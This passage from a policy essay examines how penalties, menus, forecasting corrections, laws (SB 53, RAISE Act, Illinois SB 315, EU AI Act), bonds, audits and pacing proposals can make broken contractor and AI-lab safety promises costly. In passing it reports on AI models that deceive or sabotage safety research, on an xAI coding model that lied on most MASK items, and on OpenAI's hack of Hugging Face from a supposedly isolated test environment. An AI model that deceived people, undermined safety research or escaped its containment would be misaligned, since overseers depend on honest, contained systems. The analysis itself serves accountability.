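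Contractors improved after the announcement, when a better score could still win them work. This suggests they had been able to comply all along but lacked a reason to. They also learned from their scores where they were failing, which could have corrected some sincere overconfidence. However, the company scored safety and workmanship, not the accuracy of bids, so the study is only indirect evidence about lowballing.

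A buyer could score accuracy in the same way and use the record to avoid favouring firms that underbid. If one firm's jobs usually cost 20% more than it bid and another's cost 2% more, the buyer can add those percentages before comparing their offers. This works only for firms with several finished projects, which excludes newcomers. It also does little to discourage lowballing by a firm that does not expect to bid again, whether because it is nearly bankrupt or because the project is a one-off, such as an opera house.

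### Bids on time as well as price

Some American highway departments ask contractors to bid a number of days as well as a price. They multiply the days by a dollar value that reflects the daily cost of roadworks to drivers, add the result to the price, and choose the lowest total. The contractor then pays a penalty for each day it takes beyond the number it bid.

The penalty for each late day has to match the value of a day used in scoring bids. Suppose the buyer values each day saved at $10,000 but charges only $6,000 for each day late. A firm that needs 100 days can promise 80. This improves its score by $200,000, so it can raise its price by that amount without weakening its bid. It later pays $120,000 in penalties and keeps $80,000. If the penalty were also $10,000 a day, the firm would pay back the full $200,000.

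*Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) compares California highway contracts awarded between 2003 and 2008. Contractors with time incentives finished 30% to 40% faster than those on otherwise similar contracts. The work cost more, but the benefit to drivers exceeded the extra cost. These results show that contractors can speed up when paid to, but not that they forecast better, since a firm can keep an optimistic promise by adding night shifts.

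Bidders who sincerely believe their optimistic schedules still win these auctions, because they don't expect to pay the penalty. But they do pay it if they finish late, which gives them a reason to estimate more carefully next time.

However, tough penalties can attract the wrong firms. *Pay for Performance in Procurement* (Ganuza, Gómez and Hanazono, 2023) shows that strong performance incentives can lead buyers to choose worse contractors when bidders have limited liability. Tough safety standards can have the same effect. A buyer that sets high daily penalties therefore also needs a surety or a check on bidders' finances.

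### Menus that reward an honest forecast

Another approach is to offer a company a menu of contracts, so that its choice reveals its forecast. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used such menus for the companies that run gas and electricity networks. They are local monopolies, so Ofgem decides how much they can charge customers, based partly on their spending forecasts. These companies gain by forecasting too high, the opposite of lowballing, but a well-designed menu penalises errors in both directions.

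Ofgem called its scheme the Information Quality Incentive. The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers, in which Ofgem's own estimate of the necessary spending is 100.

| | Company forecasts 100 | Company forecasts 120 | Company forecasts 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending allowance | 100 | 105 | 110 |
| Company's share of any saving or overspend | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Bonus or charge | +2 | −1 | −5 |
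| Company's result if it spends 100 | **+2** | +1 | −2 |
| Company's result if it spends 120 | −8 | **−7** | −8 |
| Company's result if it spends 140 | −18 | −15 | **−14** |

A company that forecasts 120 and spends 120 exceeds its allowance by 15. It bears 40% of the excess, or 6, and pays a charge of 1, so it loses 7. It would have lost 8 with either of the other forecasts. In each of the last three rows, the company does best if its forecast matches what it spends.

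The menu also works when the company is unsure what it will spend. If spending is equally likely to be 100 or 140, the average result is −8 for a forecast of 100, −7 for 120 and −8 for 140, so the company does best by forecasting its average cost, 120. This is useful because the early Swedish estimates that Eliasson studied seemed to reflect the most likely cost rather than the average.

The menu does not help a company that is honestly mistaken about what it will spend. If it expects to spend 100, it will forecast 100 and find out later that it should have said 120. The mistake leaves it only 1 worse off than an accurate forecast would have, so it has little reason to pay for better forecasting. The designer can increase the penalty for inaccurate forecasts only by varying the companies' shares and charges more steeply.

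Ofgem introduced the first version in 2004 and dropped the scheme for the price controls that began in 2021. It had found the scheme complicated and saw little evidence of more accurate forecasts as a result. One problem was that the menu rewards honesty only if the company cannot influence the regulator's own estimate, and Ofgem based its estimate partly on the companies' forecasts. Suppose a company needs 100 but forecasts 120, and persuades the regulator to raise its estimate to 120 as well. The company then gets an allowance of 120, keeps half of the 20 it saves and still collects the bonus of 2. It gains 12 in total, compared with 2 for an honest forecast.

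### Reference class forecasting

The designs so far mostly change what a promiser gains by being wrong. Reference class forecasting instead changes how the forecast is made, basing it on the outcomes of similar past projects rather than the current project's plan, so it can correct errors even when forecasters are trying to be accurate.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe five steps. The forecaster chooses a class of comparable finished projects, finds out how they turned out, and makes an intuitive guess about where the new project belongs among them. The next step is to estimate how well such guesses have matched outcomes in the past, as a correlation between 0 and 1. Finally, the forecaster moves the guess towards the average of the class. In their example, planners guess that a railway will cost $4 billion, comparable railways cost $7 billion on average, and the correlation is 0.6. The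 corrected forecast is

$7B + 0.6 × ($4B − $7B) = $5.2B.

The forecast would stay at $4 billion if the planners' past guesses had been perfect, giving a correlation of 1, and would rise to $7 billion if those guesses had been worthless.

The formula is right only if the guesses vary about as much across projects as the true costs do. Guesses often vary more, because they reflect random error as well as the true differences between projects. If the error is independent of the true cost, the multiplier should be the square of the correlation. In the example, that makes the multiplier 0.36 and the forecast about $5.9 billion.

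Choosing the reference class is the hardest part. A narrow class may contain too few projects, and a broad one may include projects that are not comparable. A promoter could pick whichever class gives the more convenient forecast, so the method works against deception only if someone else applies it. A new technology may have no suitable class.

### British optimism uplifts

The UK Department for Transport turned the idea into standard percentages, called optimism bias uplifts, which promoters must add to their cost estimates. The percentage depends on the type of project and how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept. For a road, the uplift is 15% if the funder accepts a 50% chance of going over budget, and 32% if it accepts only a 20% chance. For a railway, the uplift is 40% if the funder accepts a 50% chance.

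There is some evidence that this works. Eliasson cites Park (2021), who found that cost overruns fell after Britain introduced reference class forecasting, and Odeck and colleagues (2015), who found that they fell dramatically in Norway after outside experts began reviewing the first estimates. But fewer overruns do not necessarily mean cheaper projects, because a bigger budget makes an overrun less likely even if nobody plans or builds any better. Eliasson found that Swedish project managers have little reason to look for savings while costs are below the original estimate. Adding a generous uplift to the estimate could make this worse.

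Eliasson and Fosgerau object that a uniform uplift doesn't improve the choice of projects. Suppose a government can afford one of two tunnels. The first is estimated at 90 but will cost 110, while the second is estimated at 100 and will cost 100. Adding 20% raises the estimates to 108 and 120, so the government still picks the first tunnel, which will cost more, though it will have set aside nearly enough money. Demanding a better ratio of benefits to costs would increase the bias.

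Using different uplifts for different types of project can change which project is chosen. If a road and a railway would bring the same benefits and both have cost estimates of 100, the British uplifts raise the estimates to 115 for the road and 140 for the railway, so the road is the better choice. The correction formula can also change the ranking of similar projects if some guesses are more reliable than others. Suppose planners whose correlation is 0.8 guess that a second railway will cost $4.5 billion. Its corrected forecast is $5.0 billion, which is now lower than the first railway's $5.2 billion.

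To counter selection, Eliasson prefers to investigate more projects than the government intends to build and cancel those that turn out badly. This would also make deception less effective, since a low first estimate would no longer guarantee that a project gets built. Of these designs, it addresses lowballing most completely but is the hardest to carry out, because voters resent losing a promised road and other plans may already depend on it.

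Uplifts also leave promoters free to let costs rise after approval. The Department for Transport therefore advised that local authorities should pay part of any increase. The authority pays at least half of any overrun up to half the size of the uplift, and everything beyond that. For example, a road with an estimate of 100 and an uplift of 15 has a budget of 115. If it costs 130, the authority pays at least half of the first 7.5 of the overrun and all of the remaining 7.5, for a total of at least 11.25.

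This works like a bond on the promoter, who is responsible for many of the lowest estimates but is not bound by an ordinary performance bond. It may also deter poorer authorities from proposing worthwhile projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues would go further and require private investors to put up at least a third of the money, without a government guarantee. But the Channel Tunnel was privately financed and still exceeded its forecast, so private money helps only if the investors make their own estimates.

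### The Edinburgh tram

Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, for Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram. The line's promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £319 million. An independent review compared the line with 46 finished rail projects and concluded that the cost was more likely to be £357 million, with a 50% chance of going over, and that reducing that chance to 20% would require a budget of £400 million.

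The city later planned a line from the airport to Newhaven, with a budget of £545 million and an opening in 2011, according to Railway Gazette. The line opened in 2014 and ended at York Place, short of Newhaven. Lord Hardie, who led a public inquiry into the project, put its cost at £835.7 million, as reported in The Edinburgh Reporter's *Live breaking news Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report published today* (2023). That is 53% more than the budget for the full line to Newhaven.

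The 2004 forecast covered only Line 2, so these figures don't test it directly. They suggest that the review was right to be more pessimistic than the promoters, and that even its cautious figure might have been too low. The £400 million budget was 57% above the base cost. Adding 57% to £545 million gives about £855 million, slightly more than the final cost, but the £855 million would have covered the whole line to Newhaven, and the £545 million may already have included an allowance for risk. A single overrun also doesn't refute the forecast, since one project in five is expected to exceed a budget set this way.

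The forecast also had less influence than it should have. According to The Herald's *Edinburgh tram inquiry reveals litany of avoidable failures*, the inquiry found that Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), the council's company in charge of the project, had not followed the guidance on optimism bias in several versions of its business case. This led to underestimates of the project's costs. TIE had also intended to shift more of the risk to the contractors, but failed. The Independent reports that the construction consortium won higher payments in a series of meetings in 2008, and that Lord Hardie called TIE's negotiating "inept". He also found that the business cases shown to councillors in 2007 were "misleading" about the allowance for risk, three years after an independent review had measured that risk for one of the planned lines.

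## Laws and proposals that would make broken AI safety promises costly

Until 2026, no American law specifically penalised an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has done so since January. It requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine, and none of it goes to recruits or customers who relied on the promise.

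SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. In those cases, the attorney general doesn't have to prove what the developer believed when it wrote the promise. The need for that kind of proof is the main weakness of the American rule against buying-in.

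But many promises fall outside the framework. If OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to alignment today, SB 53 might penalise it for making the pledge in bad faith, but would not penalise it merely for failing to keep the pledge unless the pledge was part of its framework.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of these rules. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show how they will comply by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to writing a safety framework and following it. Breaking the Code isn't automatically a breach of the Act, but it weakens a developer's claim to have complied.

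| Law | Main duties apply from | Maximum fine | Annual outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 for frameworks | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

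General laws against deception apply too. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that would mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them, without proving intent. Investors can sue over false statements of fact in a share prospectus, even if the company believed them. Forecasts are harder to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in such a document is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. A lab that gave investors an optimistic date for meeting a safety goal while hiding more pessimistic internal estimates would risk liability under this rule.

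### What a $1 million fine deters

Suppose a promise is worth B to a lab, and there is a probability p that the lab will break it and have to pay a penalty F. If the lab cares only about money, it gains by making the promise whenever

B > pF.

If a developer has a 50% chance of being fined $1 million over a promise, the law deters only promises worth less than $500,000 to it. Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than $200 million, so a promise that helps attract a single recruit could easily be worth more than $500,000.

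The probability p also depends on enforcement. If a lab breaks half its promises but the attorney general wins a fine for only one broken promise in five, p is 0.1, and the fine deters only promises worth less than $100,000 to the lab.

Lawmakers originally proposed larger fines. A California State Assembly analysis shows that the legislature cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception before passing the bill. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. European fines are much larger. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, which would deter promises worth up to $300 million at the same p of 0.5.

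Even a huge fine for breaking a promise has little effect on a lab that can rewrite the promise first. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose the embarrassment of rewriting a promise is as bad for a lab as losing $2 million. If the lab sees that it is about to miss a commitment, it will rewrite it whether the fine is $10 million or $100 million. The fine then falls mainly on labs that are careless or don't want to admit they are changing course.

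### Complaints and lawsuits

SB 53 could have had its first formal test a month after it took effect, when The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the coding model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework required safeguards against such models deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

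Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test.

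OpenAI published this interpretation in the model's safety report, when it already needed that reading to justify the release. SB 53 would have allowed the company to amend the framework beforehand. That easy legal alternative makes a deliberate breach less likely, but it also suggests that nobody at OpenAI checked the wording carefully enough. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If lawmakers applied the same principle to safety frameworks, labs would have a reason to clear up ambiguities early.

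In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). As of early December 2026, there was still no public record of a fine under SB 53.

Some disputes depend on definitions that the developer controls. In February, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's side, reports that Google first said the old evaluations applied and later said it had run additional ones. SB 53 requires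 a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what counts and explains how in its own framework.

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't trigger SB 53's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of the incidents developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. Several state attorneys general then wrote to the company, complaining that it had "failed to confirm" that its supposedly isolated test environment really was (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

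In mid-November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Florida's Attorney General has filed a separate complaint under that state's law against deceptive business practices. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the FTC was also investigating OpenAI and other developers.

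These cases could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines. California's unfair competition law, for example, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation, so misleading 10,000 people could cost up to $25 million. The investigations may also reveal what OpenAI's leaders privately expected. California had already served the company with a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

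OpenAI also made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured as a public benefit corporation. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. These promises are more like a procurement contract than promises in a blog post are, because OpenAI got something specific in return and the officials who granted it can hold the company to them.

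### Bonds and insurance

A lab could post a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent body found that it had broken a specific promise. This would suit a pledge to publish a report by a certain date, or to devote a defined share of computing power to safety. It would work much less well for a goal like solving alignment, because people would disagree about whether the lab had achieved it, and a lab that made an honest attempt and failed could lose as much as one that broke its promise.

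The size of the bond matters less than whether the promise is worth keeping. In the earlier lowballing example, a lab made a pledge that would cost 100 to keep and bring goodwill worth 30, because it saw an 80% chance of dropping the pledge at a cost of only 5. If it also had to forfeit a bond of 7.5, the expected cost would be

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (5 + 7.5) = 30,

so it would gain nothing by making the pledge. With any larger bond it would stay silent, and it would spend no more on safety than before. If the goodwill were worth 120, however, a bond of more than 95 would lead the lab to make the pledge and keep it. Bonds therefore weed out insincere promises but produce more safety only where someone values a kept promise enough.

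Insurance premiums would put a price on the risk a lab creates. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for compulsory liability insurance, and for punitive damages when a smaller accident could have been a catastrophe. Like a surety, an insurer would examine a lab before covering it and lose money if it shared the lab's optimism. If regulators published the premiums, outsiders would have a risk estimate from a company that, unlike the lab, isn't trying to recruit researchers.

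But insurers have few past AI accidents to base prices on, and none could pay for the worst possible accidents. Insurance also covers harm, not broken promises, so a lab could drop a safety measure without penalty until its policy came up for renewal.

### Audits and track records

Illinois requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An early version of SB 53 also required annual audits, but the final law left them out. They would have started in 2030 to give the new industry time to grow, according to another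 California State Assembly analysis.

Auditors can discover when a lab is deceiving itself as well as when it is deceiving others, because they check what the lab has done and not only what it says. But the lab chooses and pays them, and unlike a surety, they don't have to cover the loss if they are wrong. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. A regulator could remove much of this incentive by assigning auditors to labs.

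Auditors also need someone to act on what they find. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives to place outside evaluators inside labs. Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants rules requiring companies to fix the faults evaluators find.

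A cheaper option would be for regulators to publish every dated safety promise in its original wording, along with what happened by the due date, so that recruits and customers could see which labs tend to promise too much. The Midas Project already does something similar, but it has to rely mainly on public information. The state laws don't fill this gap. California will report on safety incidents every year from 2027, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, so readers won't be able to tell which lab had the most.

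As with contractors, a lab's record of keeping its promises is more useful for judging routine promises than one-off research goals. The record would also have to show how difficult each promise was to keep, or a lab could build a perfect record by promising only to write internal reports.

### Government purchasing terms

Governments could write safety commitments into their contracts and stop buying from labs that break them. A contract worth $200 million, like the one the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, gives a lab more reason to comply than a $1 million fine. Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that lies about meeting the terms in order to get paid can also owe three times the government's loss.

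In the Pentagon dispute, however, the government used its purchasing power to remove limits. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a federal buyer could in principle override a lab's duty to follow its own framework. Purchasing terms are therefore a weak safeguard when the buyer cares most about capability. They would work better for buyers such as hospitals or state governments, though these may lack the staff to check compliance.

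### Proposals from the labs' leaders

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on developers to pace the development of advanced AI. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build its successor. A lab that is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival would keep that lead if both had to wait 75 days, so it would lose much less than it would by waiting alone. Outsiders could also check a fixed wait more easily than a promise of adequate safeguards. But somebody must decide which models count as much more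 powerful, and a lab that wants to avoid the wait has a reason to say its model doesn't.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A shared numerical limit would stop each lab from choosing its own danger threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Ofgem had a similar problem when companies influenced the benchmark it used to judge them. The limits would also be another voluntary promise unless a government or an enforceable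 agreement backed them.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged the labs in September to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI's request to extend SB 53 to models still in training, saying that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead.

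This suspicion is reasonable, since the leading labs can afford compliance more easily than newcomers can. But a lab's refusal to slow down unilaterally is weak evidence that it is insincere, because in the AI race model a lab can have good reason to refuse even if it wants an enforceable limit on everyone. The proposals would be more convincing if the labs accepted terms that hurt the leaders most, such as longer waits for the most capable models.

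### Penalties may shrink the promises

If a lab can be fined only for breaking its promises, its safest policy is to promise very little. Anthropic may have done this. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with defined levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so breaking them would not bring a fine for breaching the legal framework.

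The law may have had less effect than this case suggests. Anthropic kept its voluntary policy when it published the legal one. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, but SB 53 would have allowed that even if the promise had been in the legal document, provided that Anthropic published a justification. The voluntary policy also isn't entirely exempt from the law, since a false statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could be illegal wherever it appears. OpenAI seems to have left itself more exposed, because the Midas Project's complaint concerned the detailed framework that OpenAI actually uses.

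Labs can also make a promise vaguer without dropping it. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could identify the apparent breach only because xAI had named a test and a number. If xAI had promised "appropriate honesty", nobody could have shown that it broke the promise. A law that punishes only provable breaches would therefore be hardest on the labs that make the clearest promises.

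A third danger is that a large fine for mishandling a dangerous model would give developers more reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, an incentive Anthropic found in its old policy.

### Replies to the objection

It would be good if penalties stopped labs from making pledges they didn't expect to keep, because recruits and legislators could then put more trust in the rest. Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's rewritten policy partly on these grounds. But penalties could also deter promises that labs are unsure they can keep, and even an uncertain promise can make a lab safer by giving employees something to hold their managers to.

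A better response is to set minimum requirements, so that labs can't avoid the penalty by saying nothing. The state laws do this only partly. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, such as securing model weights, but mostly lets the developer decide how much to do about each. New York's law requires slightly more, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The EU's Code goes further by naming four risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control and help with chemical and biological weapons.

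Dean Ball, an AI policy commentator cited by Gallagher, argues that legislators can't write good technical standards because AI changes too quickly. Gallagher replies that legislators don't have to write them. In the United States, a private board of experts writes accounting standards under the supervision of a federal regulator, and a similar body could write and update safety standards for AI. Labs would probably supply many of its experts, so it would need members who gain nothing from weak standards.

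Lawmakers could also make promises harder to weaken at the last minute. Under SB 53, a lab can publish a change after making it. If the law had required 30 days' notice before a lab weakened a promise, Anthropic could not have relaxed its rules on insiders eight days before they applied. It would have had to delay the model or meet the old standard. Labs could still strengthen their promises immediately. Such a rule would resemble the European limits on changing a contract after it is awarded. It would reduce the value of an optimistic promise without penalizing labs that admit a mistake early.

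A law that binds every lab would address the reason labs give for weakening their safety promises, which is competition. The Next Web's report on OpenAI's August pause quoted a Google DeepMind employee who asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" If the law requires every lab to use the same safeguard, a careful lab no longer loses customers to a rival that skips it. American law can't bind every Chinese developer, though, and Amodei accepts that US companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

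Common minimum standards still need larger penalties than the states now impose. Once a promise is compulsory, a lab will compare the expected fine with what it saves by breaking the rule. If skipping a required safeguard saves $50 million and the chance of a fine is 50%, the fine has to exceed $100 million to outweigh the savings. A $1 million fine would deter the lab only through bad publicity.

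The state laws may also not last. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so labs that persuaded Congress to pass such a law could escape the fines without rewriting their promises.
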